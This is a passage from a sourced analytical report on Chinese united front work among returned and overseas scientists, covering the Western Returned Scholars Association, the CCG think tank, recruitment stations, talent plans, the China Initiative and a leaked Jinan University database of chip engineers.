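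The next day, Yang set out a programme based on these instructions. The CPPCC's *Ninth board of directors of WRSA holds first presidents’ meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that Yang wants the board to guide returnees to "follow the Party in words and actions" and plan its work within the Party's overall strategy. Local organisations are to strengthen the "pipeline of representative figures" among returnees. The association therefore partly serves to find the people whom officials must train and monitor under the united front regulations. Yang also asked for clearer internal rules and more help with members' "pressing difficulties", and a returnee might join for that help with little interest in the politics.

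### The three roles in practice

As a talent pool, the association helps returnees find work and start businesses, and tries to attract others. *Overseas Chinese Students and Scholars in China's Drive for Innovation* (Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe, 2020), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes its online jobs platform. In December 2018 the Harbin Institute of Technology used the platform to advertise research posts at a new institute for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and the civilian economy. In September 2019 Beihang advertised for postdoctoral researchers on aircraft engines and gas turbines. These notices show that the jobs on offer included defence research, but not how many people applied or where the applicants had trained.

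Local officials have their own reasons to want returnees. When the city of Nanyang, in Henan, set up its association in October 2019, the head of the city's united front department asked it to enrol more members, build contacts with students and experts overseas, and attract people to start businesses in Henan. Chinascope takes this from documents that the Epoch Times said it had obtained, including a list of 343 returnees in the city with their degrees, jobs, countries of study, home addresses and political status. Of these, 129 (38 per cent) were Party members, although united front work is formally aimed at people outside the Party. If the list is genuine, it looks more like a general register of educated residents than a selection of promising targets.

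The association also has a part in the Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of China's programmes for recruiting researchers from abroad. The Party's Organization Department, which controls appointments within the Party, ran the plan. Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe found that the WRSA promoted it and managed the official association for its participants, the Thousand Talents Plan Experts Association. According to an article on the WRSA's website, a deputy head of the UFWD gave both associations specific guidance in 2017 to work together in support of the plan's recruits within China. This is stronger evidence of the UFWD's authority over the two bodies than an organisation chart, because it records a senior official directing them. But the guidance concerned support for recruits after they had arrived, and is not evidence that any recruit took orders from the UFWD or that the WRSA chose who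 received an award.

The association's second role is to advise on policy. A committee collects members' proposals and passes them to the government. According to the USC page, some of these were under consideration "at the highest levels" when the committee's delegation visited. Members benefit too, because a scientist who thinks that research grants are badly designed, or that a visa rule keeps good people away, gains a route to officials who might change it. The association's publications don't make clear how often the advice has any effect.

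The association is most likely to come into contact with foreign scientists through its role in people-to-people diplomacy. Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe count at least 17 branches named after the countries where members studied. Much of the branches' membership is in China, although their names can suggest offices abroad. The American branch claims more than 6,000 members in its Beijing chapter alone. The Beihang dean, who earned a doctorate in Toulouse in 1996 and later helped run a joint Chinese–European space mission, headed the France–Belgium branch until this year. Beihang University's *Academician Cao Jinbin elected vice president of WRSA's 9th Council* (2026) says the branch deepened exchanges with the two countries in science, culture and business. It also credits the branch with matching advanced foreign technology and management experience to China's needs, and so contributing to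 the country's technological self-reliance. The same exchange could be both ordinary collaboration, as a French physicist might describe it, and service to national strategy, as a Chinese official might.

Outside China, the association depends on looser relationships. Its earlier introduction lists 35 overseas directors and "close contact" with more than 100 groups of Chinese students and scholars in the main countries where they study. Although that phrase suggests affiliation, the introduction does not name the groups or state that the association appoints their leaders or pays their costs. A group might count as a close contact simply because its president attends a reception in Beijing each year.

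Lloyd-Damnjanovic and Bowe also write that the association "carries out influence operations" by spreading propaganda that praises scholars who repay China with their expertise. Their example is a study session held by the Chengdu branch in 2018, where a professor of new materials praised the Party and promised to use scientific knowledge for the country's development. The session was political, but it was held in Chengdu for the branch's own members, so "influence operation" is an odd name for it. They are more careful about individuals. They assume that most Chinese students in America do legitimate academic work, and that a minority of unknown size takes part in the programmes they describe.

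### An AI workshop in Dalian

In November 2026 two district branches of the WRSA in Dalian, a port city in north-eastern China, hosted a session on artificial intelligence for returnees. The districts' united front departments oversaw it. *大连市沙河口区委统战部、甘井子区委统战部联合举办留学人员AI实用技术交流会*, published on 中国侨网, a news site for overseas Chinese affairs, gives the Dalian united front authorities' own account of the event.

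The session was about using AI in a business, although the organisers' names alone might suggest a discussion of how to acquire foreign AI technology. A speaker with years of experience running companies explained how AI can help managers and how a firm can build up its digital assets, then demonstrated some AI workflows and took questions. The audience consisted of association members, local officials and representatives of the "new social strata", the Party's term for groups such as private-sector professionals. The account mentions no foreign guests and nothing about AI safety or research.

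Most of the political content comes at the end of the write-up. According to the write-up, the session carried out the plan for a themed month of work with the new social strata and fulfilled the WRSA's duty as a bridge, and the two departments promise to keep guiding returnees to turn love of country into service. District officials have to report this sort of activity to their superiors, and a practical class on a popular subject easily attracts an audience. It may also help the officials get to know local business owners, which is a normal purpose of united front work.

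The association can also sponsor scientific meetings. A Beihang chemist who joined its national council in June has organised seminars on AI and new materials through the association. Beihang presents them as a contribution to technological self-reliance, but researchers also used them to share recent results. To judge whether such a seminar posed any risk, a foreign participant would need to know what was presented and who attended, because the sponsor's name would not help much.

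### The Center for China and Globalization

The association's link with the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank, is harder to establish. Wang Huiyao and Mable Miao Lu founded CCG in Beijing in 2008. It studies subjects such as migration, trade and China's foreign relations, and is well known to foreign embassies and visiting scholars.

The USC page says the WRSA "has created a think tank", meaning CCG. The delegation that visited the university came from the association's policy committee and included Wang, who was a vice-chairman of the association and the director general of CCG, and Miao, whom the page lists as a research associate of the committee. A 2015 CCG press release also named the association's suggestions committee as one of CCG's two initiators. Boao Forum for Asia's conference biography, *WANG Huiyao* (2016), calls CCG one of the top independent think tanks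 in China and Asia. It also lists Wang's posts at the returned scholars' association and as a counsellor to the State Council.

CCG rejected this account of its origins in a March 2023 statement, denying that the WRSA had founded, run or financed it. It said its staff had wrongly named the association as an initiator because private think tanks in China face strict legal requirements and a link to a respected, century-old organisation was useful. CCG describes Wang's role in the association as an advisory seat on the council, not a job. It says its own money comes mainly from private and corporate donors, with none from the government.

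This explanation is believable, since a private body in China has good reason to look well connected. If it is true, CCG misdescribed its origins in 2015, when the link was useful at home, and corrected the record only after the link had become awkward abroad. The USC page gives some independent support to the older version, though its author may have repeated what the visitors said. CCG probably grew out of the circle around the association's policy committee, whatever its legal status was. The case that the association controls CCG today is much weaker. A 2024 report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, describes CCG as private and without official government affiliation.

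Although CCG is private, it is still within the Party's reach. The Party's International Liaison Department coordinates an alliance of think tanks, including CCG, that supports the Belt and Road Initiative. But in 2021, after CCG hosted an event at which Chinese scholars criticised the country's propaganda for foreign audiences, posts about the event began to disappear from the internet. This apparent censorship suggests that CCG is not simply a mouthpiece for the Party.

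Exchange with foreigners is a large part of CCG's work. In 2018 the Wilson Center in Washington invited Wang to a panel on Chinese influence operations, and Senator Marco Rubio asked the centre to disclose Wang's affiliation with the UFWD. Wang did not confirm his attendance and instead visited three other American institutions, including the Heritage Foundation. CCG called the trip a form of Track II diplomacy. Pekingnology's *Role of returnee students in education, technological development, and opening up* covers a seminar that CCG held in December 2023 on returnees and international exchange. The Wire China's *Henry Huiyao Wang on How China Views the Trade War* (2025) reports that Wang led a group of Chinese scholars to the United States in April 2025, where they met academics and business leaders.

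None of these accounts mentions a dialogue on AI governance, and other organisations run the best-known AI safety dialogues with China. CCG receives many foreign visitors, so it may still have held smaller meetings on the subject. If it did, its disputed origins would be a reason to ask who paid for the meeting and who chose the participants, but would not show that the WRSA or the UFWD was behind it.

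### What membership shows about a returned AI scientist

Suppose a computer scientist earns a doctorate in Toronto, returns to a university in Beijing, and later appears on a list of WRSA members. The university may well have its own branch, since more than 670 universities and institutes do. Joining offers her contacts, a way to send proposals to officials, and perhaps some help with practical problems. It also gives the Party an easy way to reach her, and her details are probably in a database. Even so, she may never have received a request about a foreign colleague or a meeting abroad.

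Membership in the association, like the titles in the hypothetical dialogue, does little to identify people who have been tasked, because many people who have not been tasked also have it. It could still be some evidence, since the 340,000 members are a small minority of the millions of Chinese people who have returned from study abroad, and those who join may be unusually willing to help the Party. But membership is probably much more common among senior scientists than among returnees as a whole, because the branches most want to enrol them. Senior scientists are also the most likely to be invited to an AI safety dialogue. The association does not publish the share of them who are members.

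A leadership post in the association is more informative than ordinary membership. Its vice-presidents have passed political selection and met a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and the association's new president expects them to guide others to follow the Party. A foreign participant could reasonably expect a vice-president to be cautious about contradicting official policy in a meeting. But the president of a major Chinese university would have to be cautious anyway, so even this title may add little to what one could already infer from the person's job.

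A notice showing that the association chose who went to a dialogue, paid their fares or asked them for a report afterwards would be much more informative.

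## Overseas professional associations and recruitment stations

An overseas professional association is a group of ethnic Chinese scientists, engineers or other professionals based outside China. Hundreds exist, and many have no dealings with the Party. But some find people and technology for Chinese institutions, some of them under paid contracts. Such a contract is much better evidence of this work than membership in the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA).

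Members have ordinary reasons to join. *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, CSET, 2020) points out that the groups help people who face a "bamboo ceiling", the informal limits on how far Chinese employees rise in Western workplaces. It cites a survey from the early 2000s in which nearly half of Chinese professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area relied on such groups for news of jobs and technology. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent had been to China on business in the previous three years, and a fifth regularly exchanged technical information with friends, former classmates or business contacts there. Much of this exchange would probably continue without the united front.

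### From a first meeting to a paid post

The first contact often comes through a consulate or a visiting delegation. By the early 1990s the Chinese government had 52 education offices in its embassies and consulates. The political scientist David Zweig, quoted by Fedasiuk and Weinstein, says these offices helped form more than 2,000 student associations and over 300 professional ones, so some groups had official contacts from the start. Others built them later and are proud of them. The New Jersey Chinese Computer Professionals Society, which runs discussions on job security and interview skills, tells its Chinese readers that it has "close and good relations" with the consulate in New York and the science ministry.

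An invitation to China comes next. Officials at first wanted scientists to move back for good, but too few did. *CCP-linked professional associations in France and their role in technology transfer* (Bigey, 2024) explains that in 2001 five ministries set out how people living abroad could serve the country "through various means", including doing research for a Chinese organisation and joining a professional association. An education ministry programme sponsored short visits. The founders of the Silicon Valley Chinese Overseas Business Association went on two of these trips, in 1998 and 1999, before formally setting up the association. Such visits continue. *Overseas PhDs explore new opportunities in Fuzhou* (China Services Info, 2025) describes a December 2025 conference where more than 100 people with foreign doctorates toured local research centres and heard about recruitment policies.

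After some visits, the two sides may sign an agreement. In December 2000 the same Silicon Valley association signed one with the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office of Sichuan province. The association agreed to recommend "excellent overseas talent" in science, technology and economics, and to advise on the province's information industry. In return, the office would match these people with openings in Sichuan and protect their legal rights. This counts as tasking, but the work was open and lawful, and the association posted the agreement on its website.

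A recruitment station is a more businesslike version of this arrangement, in which a Chinese body contracts an overseas group or company to find and refer scientific talent. Chemistry World's *China has 600 outposts across the world to recruit scientists* notes that a station may have no clear physical presence. Running one may just be a second job for an association's president.

The station then looks for people with the skills its Chinese partner needs. According to Bigey, associations collect information on new technology in the host country, build databases of scholars and help recruit some of them, sometimes at the request of a particular Chinese client. A scientist might first learn of this through a friendly invitation to a seminar.

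If the referral succeeds, the station gets a bonus and the scientist gets money or a post. A station could receive up to 150,000 renminbi a year for running costs and up to 200,000 for each recruit, according to *Hunting the Phoenix*, a National Association of Scholars commentary on Joske's research. One recruit could bring in more than a year's running costs. This rewards persistence and gives stations a reason to exaggerate their part in recruiting someone who would have gone anyway.

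### What a talent plan offers

Recruits often get their posts through talent plans, government programmes that subsidise the hiring of researchers and entrepreneurs from abroad. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, dates from 2008. *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020), The Strategist's summary of Joske's report on the subject, reports more than 200 plans, over 80 per cent of them run by provinces, cities or districts. Bigey cites official Chinese figures that put recruitment by the end of 2016 at more than 6,000 people through the Thousand Talents Plan and more than 53,900 through local plans. Together these make up nearly all of the "60,000 scientists" often mentioned in this debate, though the local total includes technology entrepreneurs as well as scholars.

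The talent plans are open to people with no Chinese ancestry. CSET's *Detailed Rules for the Thousand Talents Program High-Level Foreign Expert Project*, a translation of the official rules for one part of the program, gives a target of 50 to 100 foreign experts a year for about ten years. The State Administration of Foreign Experts Affairs, a government agency, ran that part, and the Party's Organization Department ran the program as a whole. Neither is the UFWD, so a scientist can join a talent plan without any united front body being involved.

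Recruiters deal with individual scientists rather than their universities, and often let recruits keep their existing jobs. *Employment Contract*, a sample that the U.S. National Science Foundation has published with the names removed, runs for five years and requires at least 60 days a year at a Chinese university, where the expert helps train students. A professor could fit 60 days into the summer, and an employer might never notice. Whether this is a problem depends on what the professor has told the employer and any agency that funds the research. The Strategist notes that many recruits resign, move to China and break no rules.

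There is evidence that recruits often do not disclose their participation. An investigation at Texas A&M University linked more than 100 staff and visiting scholars to Chinese recruitment programmes, and only five had disclosed their involvement. Fifty-four scientists lost their jobs after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, raised concerns about undisclosed foreign money, nearly all of it from China. These figures do not distinguish people who hid a second salary from those who misread a form. Disclosure rules differed between American agencies at the time, and many researchers did not understand them.

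### What 208 associations wrote about themselves

Fedasiuk and Weinstein wanted to know how many associations openly take part in this work. They drew their sample mainly from two large federations of Chinese professional associations and the overseas contacts of a talent programme run by China's national science association. They added 50 groups they came across along the way and left out student societies and alumni clubs, for a total of 208 associations. They then searched each group's "About Us" page, or an archived substitute, for phrases connected with technology transfer.

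They found such phrases for 126 groups, or 61 per cent. Of the full sample, 102 groups (49 per cent) advertised exchanges of technical information, 67 (32 per cent) advertised bringing scientists to China, and 27 (13 per cent) mentioned work for talent plans. Many groups did more than one of these things. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States. The rest were in 21 other countries, with Germany, Canada and France among those with the most groups.

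Fedasiuk and Weinstein warn that the sample behind their 61 per cent figure may not represent Chinese professional associations in general. One of the two federations existed to bring "high-end overseas talents and advanced technology" to China, so its members were likely to mention such work.

The search terms were also very broad. "Exchange and cooperation", a phrase hardly any scientific society would avoid, was enough to count as exchanging technical information. The terms for bringing scientists to China included *huaqiao*, the ordinary word for overseas Chinese, so a group that merely described its members that way could have been counted. "Belt and Road Initiative" and "state-owned enterprise" counted as signs of work for talent plans. Because the search identified groups by the words they used, the true share that move technology to China could be well below 61 per cent. It could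 also be higher if some groups do this work without advertising it.

Studying associations from a distance through their websites can also lead to mistakes. Fedasiuk and Weinstein date a French investment association to 1901, but Bigey says this is wrong. The date probably comes from the 1901 law under which French non-profit groups register, since they often mention the year.

Fedasiuk and Weinstein's comparison of the Chinese and English pages of 53 associations is more telling. Of the 41 associations whose pages mentioned technology transfer, 19 had left important passages out of the English version, compared with one of the other 12. For instance, a Houston group told Chinese readers that it worked with the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office and received official delegations, but mentioned neither in English. Fedasiuk and Weinstein suspect that some groups deliberately give the two audiences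 different impressions. That seems right for some of them, although volunteers who run a small society may translate only what they think English readers want. The comparison group of 12 is also very small.

They also searched the websites of the UFWD and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office for the 208 names. Articles there praised 54 of the 126 groups that advertised technology transfer (43 per cent) and 29 per cent of those that did not. The difference is barely statistically significant. Most of the praise was for sending delegations, meeting officials or holding joint events, so it is evidence of affiliation.

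Fedasiuk and Weinstein estimate that about 145,000 people belong to the 126 groups. They stress that members may not know that their association advertises technology transfer. They also could not tell which groups act as instruments of the Party or the state, and which exchange technology because scientists like to share what they know. In principle, they divide associations into independent groups, groups that the Party has co-opted and groups that Chinese officials founded, but public information is rarely good enough to show which kind a particular group is. Few people are alarmed that the Japanese Technology Professionals Association in Silicon Valley also works closely with its consulate.

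### Counting the stations

Joske compiled a database of 600 recruitment stations for *Hunting the phoenix* (2020), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The United States had the most, at least 146, according to The Strategist. Germany and Australia had 57 each, and Britain, Canada, Japan and France each had more than 40. *'More scrutiny needed' on Chinese talent recruitment*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the number of new stations rose from around 20 a year in 2010–15 to 115 in 2018.

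The number of contracts is a poor measure of results, because a busy station and one that never found anybody each count once. Chinese local governments have targets to meet, and an official can easily show activity by signing another station in Munich. The recruitment totals are large, but they cover every route into the talent plans, so they don't show how many people came through a station.

It is also unclear how much of the network belongs to the united front. In his abstract, Joske describes the overseas organisations that run most stations as "often linked" to the united front system but gives no figure. The link could be as slight as an honorary title held by an organisation's president, and it concerns the organisation abroad. Who signed the contract on the Chinese side matters more for tasking. If a provincial Overseas Chinese Affairs Office signed it, a united front body is paying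 for recruitment. A station contracted by a Chinese university's personnel office works for that university, whatever titles the organisation's president holds.

Bigey's study of France examines 20 associations that help move knowledge and technology to China and together claim more than 10,000 members. It also identifies 71 recruitment stations that French-based groups and companies ran for united front agencies, local governments, companies and universities. The number of stations is well above Joske's figure for France from four years earlier. The difference may reflect new contracts, a more thorough search, or both.

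All 20 associations had significant ties to the Chinese party-state, particularly to united front agencies. Bigey chose them for their activity in technology transfer, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese associations in France. An earlier survey that Bigey cites found 95 professional associations across Europe, 47 of which had statements about technology transfer on their websites.

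In Bigey's view, most of what these associations do is legal, which is part of the difficulty. France controls exports of sensitive goods and screens foreign investments, but a conversation or a visiting professorship is neither. Bigey worries most about conflicts of interest. A member of an association that recruits for a Chinese city may urge a French laboratory to cooperate with that city, and the laboratory may take this for a colleague's impartial advice. Some researchers also accepted visiting posts in China without telling their French employers. In one case, an association introduced a French Nobel laureate in laser physics to an advisory committee at Peking University whose members included the designer of China's first neutron bomb. The designer's presence was a good reason for the laureate to ask questions, but it does not show that anyone passed on anything sensitive.

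French institutions sometimes gave these associations access. One of the 20 ran the official China programme of Station F, the country's largest start-up incubator, for several years, and the association's president was invited to join the prime minister's delegation to China in 2018. Bigey reads this as a sign that such groups pass as legitimate partners. It may equally be that French officials wanted introductions in China and knew these groups could provide them.

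The same thing could happen in AI. One federation that Fedasiuk and Weinstein sampled and connect with the UFWD planned to devote its October 2020 forum in Manchester to artificial intelligence and advanced manufacturing. An AI researcher who spoke at such a forum would do well to check whether any of the organisers held a station contract. A contract would show that the organiser had an interest in recruiting attendees, but not that it was trying to influence their views on AI policy.

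### The rice seeds

Yan Wengui seems to be an example of a person with a united front title who was involved in an actual theft. The website studies lack such an example. Yan was a rice geneticist at a U.S. Department of Agriculture research centre in Stuttgart, Arkansas. Yu (2026) writes in *Beijing's United Front and the Quiet Transfer of Western Technology* that the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office had appointed him to a consultant committee "long before his crime".

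In the summer of 2013, officials from a crop research institute in China visited the United States. Weiqiang Zhang, a rice breeder at Ventria Bioscience in Kansas, showed them research facilities in three states. The visitors also went to Stuttgart. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Geneticist pleads guilty in plot to steal GMO rice seeds for Chinese* (2016) reports that Yan refused to give them seeds. But he went with them to a rice farm where he knew they would have a chance to steal some, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in PJ Media's *Chinese Scientist Gets 10 Years for Swiping GMO Rice in Ag Espionage* (2018). When the visitors were on their way home, customs officers found Ventria's seeds in their luggage.

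Prosecutors first charged Zhang and Yan with stealing trade secrets and conspiring to do so, according to Fox Business' *Arkansas scientist pleads in rice seed theft case*. A court convicted Zhang of conspiracy in 2017, and he received a ten-year sentence. Yan instead pleaded guilty to one count of lying to the FBI and admitted that he had known about the plan, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements*. Yu's description of Yan as "caught conspiring" to steal seeds matches the original charge better than the plea.

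Yu offers no evidence that the appointment led to the theft. The visitors came from a crop institute, not a united front body, and the offence Yan admitted was lying about what he knew of their plans. Yu does not say that the committee asked Yan for anything or put him in touch with the institute. A rice breeder in China could easily have learned of a rice geneticist in Arkansas from published research. The appointment may have helped in some way that never came out, but Yu establishes only that Yan held it and later committed a crime. Yu partly concedes this by adding that not every appointee commits espionage, and treats the case as a sign that outreach and illicit acquisition can "intersect".

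### The China Initiative and the people it caught

The American government's main response was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, has long campaigned against the programme. In *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), written for a congressional hearing, he says that in 2020 a senior official asked federal prosecutors in all 94 districts to bring cases, whether or not there was reason to think each district had any. He also says the focus moved from people who worked for the Chinese government to scientists who merely had some "nexus to China".

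In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with offences that included hiding connections to China from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant. They dropped the case a year later because they no longer believed they could prove it at trial. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022.

The figures in Yang's testimony support much of the criticism. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants in the department's own press releases were of Asian descent. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases and found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19. The other 58 may still have been serious, since other American laws cover hacking and illegal exports, but a programme announced as a campaign against economic espionage should have produced more espionage charges.

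In a study that Yang also cites, the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim examined Economic Espionage Act prosecutions over a longer period. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants between 1996 and 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The increase does not prove bias, because Chinese theft may also have increased. More theft would not as easily explain Kim's other finding, that Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or plead guilty only to false statements and receive probation. If prosecutors had applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, their cases against Asian defendants should not have failed so much more often.

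A charge of lying to investigators can cover very different conduct. Yan lied about a theft. In an earlier case, Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, told investigators she thought she had last seen a former classmate in 2011, but it was 2012. She had sent the classmate, who was by then in China, only public information. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement and later dropped all charges.

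It is less clear how many scientists the suspicion drove away. Yang cites a survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, that found widespread fear among academics of Asian descent. He also notes that new enrolments of international students fell for two years running during the initiative. But the survey finding concerns fear, not departures, and the enrolment figures cover students from every country, who had other reasons to stay away. Fedasiuk and Weinstein, by contrast, reported in 2020 that nearly 90 per cent of Chinese graduates in AI were still in the United States five years after finishing their programmes. Those graduates had mostly made their choices before the initiative began, so the figure is better evidence of America's earlier appeal than of the damage since.

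CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* takes the unusual view that the return of famous scientists to China may not be a disaster for America, or even the best outcome for China, which can benefit from its scientists while they work abroad. If that is correct, Beijing may gain more from an association that keeps a researcher in California in friendly contact with Chinese colleagues than from that researcher's return. American policies that push such researchers to leave would then hurt both countries.

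### The hearing of June 2026 and the position since

Congress took up the argument again on 25 June 2026, a month after Xi and Donald Trump had tried to steady relations at a summit (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The transcript, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026), records testimony from three witnesses. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a "whole-of-society" campaign of theft through hacking, spies, investment and academic partnerships. Michael Lucci, whose organisation State Armor works with American states on foreign threats, called the penetration of universities a national-security crisis. Yang asked for policies based on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry".

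Shedd put the loss at about $600 billion a year. A member of the committee later gave the FBI's range as $225 billion to $600 billion, which includes counterfeit goods and pirated software. Scientists and their associations could account for only part of that. No one at the hearing estimated that part, and no witness discussed recruitment stations. The main example of AI theft was a report that the Chinese company Alibaba had used distillation to copy the work of the American developer Anthropic. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which does not require a professional association.

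The witnesses agreed on more than the tone suggested. Yang accepted that Chinese espionage is a real threat. Shedd wanted more prosecutions, but based on "the facts of that activity" rather than a person's background. He said Chinese agencies do target ethnic Chinese people where that gives them access, but also recruit others, and that Beijing gains when Americans appear to be profiling by race. Both men thought companies or universities needed to know more about the risks. Yang also praised a presidential directive that standardised disclosure for federal grant applicants, because clear forms make real conflicts of interest easier to see.

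The sharpest exchange was over a social media post in which Lucci had called for 1.5 million people born in American territory and raised in China to lose their citizenship. The committee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, called this racist. Lucci, whose wife and children are of Chinese descent, rejected the charge and said he meant people with practically no ties to the United States. The argument took up much of the time members might have spent on universities.

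Recruitment has continued in 2026, less openly than before. Bigey reports that China now advertises its older plans less and has started new ones, such as the Qiming Plan, which is aimed at specialists in semiconductors and sometimes in classified fields. One of the two federations in Fedasiuk and Weinstein's sample took down its website while they were writing. When Select Committee Democrats questioned officials about research security in July 2026, Rebecca Keiser of the National Science Foundation confirmed that China was approaching American researchers. Because recruitment is less visible, studies like Joske's are harder to repeat, and there could now be more or fewer than 600 stations.

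American enforcement now relies more on disclosure than it did in 2018. A 2022 law requires applicants for federal research money to certify that they do not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, such as one whose contract requires recruits to hide the post from their employer. Some members of Congress want to return to prosecutions. The House Appropriations Committee approved report language for the 2026 budget that would in effect have revived the China Initiative, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Congress 202*, and 82 civil rights and Asian American groups asked lawmakers to remove the language.

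At the July hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called for stronger guardrails around American research, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*. Democrats replied that cuts to research budgets were driving talent away while China was offering American academics guaranteed funding. In June they had complained that the administration had also closed or cut back the federal offices that tracked foreign influence. Yu counts more than 900 American organisations with united front ties that have not registered as foreign agents, and wants clearer rules on who must register, followed by regular audits. Clearer rules would also help the associations, since many of their officers probably don't know whether hosting a delegation from Sichuan requires them to register.

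## Jinan University's database of overseas chip engineers

Files from Jinan University in Guangzhou, which came to light in November 2026, describe how researchers searched public websites for ethnic Chinese people in the chip industry and picked out the few they thought most worth winning over. Unlike a recruitment station, which depends on someone abroad who knows whom to ask, this search began in China. According to the files, the researchers' unit takes its tasks from the United Front Work Department (UFWD).

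The cybersecurity newsletter NetAskari was the first to expose the files. The fullest account is *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026), an edition of Newsweek's newsletter on China. It focuses on five short Chinese-language documents labelled "Semiconductor Leaders", out of scores in the trove.

### A university under the UFWD

Jinan was the first university that the Chinese state set up for overseas Chinese. Xinhua's *Jinan University marks 120th founding anniversary* (2026) says its name reflects a mission to reach overseas Chinese communities and spread Chinese culture. It has taught more than 600,000 students from over 170 countries and regions, so many of its graduates have no interest in politics. A search of CVs for the name may also turn up the University of Jinan, a different institution in Shandong province.

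The university is open about its tie to the united front, and seems proud of it. In July 2026 an official of its science association said in an interview carried by 中国侨网 that Jinan is directly under the central UFWD. The official also described how Jinan draws on its alumni around the world, and on overseas Chinese businesspeople and their capital, to turn research into products. That commercial work would give Jinan a reason to want contacts with chip engineers abroad even if the UFWD had never asked about them.

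The files come from the university's Big Data Center for overseas Chinese affairs. The centre says that the UFWD ordered its creation, that it formally opened in April 2021, and that its job is to complete tasks assigned by the department and its leaders. One of its confidential documents describes overseas Chinese affairs and united front work as "a contest of political ideologies", which is much blunter than the cultural mission described in Xinhua's article.

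### From 12,000 people to 11

The centre started with more than 12,000 chip professionals around the world, whom it found through LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter (now X). A LinkedIn page gives a career history and often some contacts, a patent lists the inventors and the company that owns the rights, and social media may reveal friends and opinions. Feng and Tatlow presume that the centre used AI to process all this, which is likely but unconfirmed. Much of the material is open to anyone with an account, and a commercial headhunter might well start the same way.

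The researchers then identified about 440 of these people, less than 4 per cent, as ethnic Chinese. The figure is oddly low, since Taiwan is one of the industry's main centres and many engineers of Chinese descent work in Silicon Valley. The researchers may have kept only senior people at this stage, or their method may have missed many names. Surnames are an obvious but unreliable way to sort such a list, since an engineer called Lee may be Chinese, Korean or English. The 440 are therefore probably better understood as the people who passed the centre's filter than as all the ethnic Chinese in the sample.

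The centre chose 11 "leading talents" from the 440. According to the first document, the work would include profiles of such people and the "social circle characteristics" of the group, which suggests the researchers cared about whom a person knows as well as what they can do.

The centre removed everyone it did not think was ethnic Chinese before it chose its leading talents. A Dutch specialist in chip-making machines would have been excluded, however useful their knowledge might be to China. A company that only wanted the best engineers would sort by skill and ignore ancestry. The centre's approach fits the united front regulations' focus on overseas Chinese, and differs from the talent plans, which take people of any descent.

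The profiles cover attitudes and professional networks as well as technical skill. The documents describe one Taiwanese company, name two of its senior employees, and single out one of them as a target because of "a positive attitude" towards the development of chip companies in mainland China. The centre also mapped this person's supposed professional network, which includes executives at two Chinese companies, the telecoms company ZTE and Axera Semiconductor. The entry on attitude resembles the "changes in thought" that UFWD cadres had to record in 1940.

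This is weak evidence of anyone's loyalties. A senior employee of a Taiwanese chip company has commercial reasons to speak well of mainland companies, which may be customers. A link to a ZTE executive could come from an old job, a trade fair or a contact request accepted without much thought. The centre may have been right that this person would take a call from the mainland, but that judgement is as much about business as politics.

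### What the centre recommended

The documents set out a strategy for winning over engineers like these. Its stated purpose is to help China break through technological barriers in semiconductors and gain independent control of key technologies.

The centre's first recommendation is to make contact through hometown, alumni and professional associations. Recruitment stations already work through these groups, and an engineer who would ignore a letter from a government office may well go to a dinner with old classmates. The database could also make the associations more useful to officials. In *Harnessing the People*, Yu notes that overseas groups have vertical ties to the united front system but not necessarily ties to one another. The officers of a hometown association in California may not know that one of their members knows the right people in Taiwan. A central map of contacts would let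 an official in Guangzhou see that connection and ask the right association for an introduction.

The centre also proposes to track the leading talents over the long term and adopt "precise, individualised" policies for each of them. In practice this could mean waiting until someone loses a job, sells a company or has an elderly parent to look after in China, and then making an offer that suits their situation. The documents as reported give no such examples, but an individualised policy would presumably depend on personal circumstances like these.

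The next step is to match these engineers with Chinese companies labelled "specialised, refined, unique and innovative", the official term for promising smaller firms with a technical niche. The engineers might become advisers, investors or business partners without moving to China.

Finally, the centre suggests trying out "International Talent Pioneer Zones" in Shenzhen and the Greater Bay Area, the cluster of cities around Guangzhou, Hong Kong and Macao. All five of Jinan University's campuses are in that area, including in Shenzhen. The proposal may be sound, but it would also bring money and attention to the university's own region. Chinese institutions lobby for their home provinces, much like institutions elsewhere.

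Feng and Tatlow describe the aim of these recommendations as co-optation, or getting the engineers to help China build its own chip industry and beat the United States. That is a fair reading of the strategy as a whole, but none of the recommendations calls for stealing designs or paying anyone to break a contract, and most of the individual steps would be familiar to an economic development agency in any country. The differences are who ordered the work, the selection of engineers by ancestry, and the secrecy. The legality of acting on the recommendations depends on the place and the job, since Taiwan and the United States both restrict some work by their chip engineers for Chinese companies.

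### Who has checked the files

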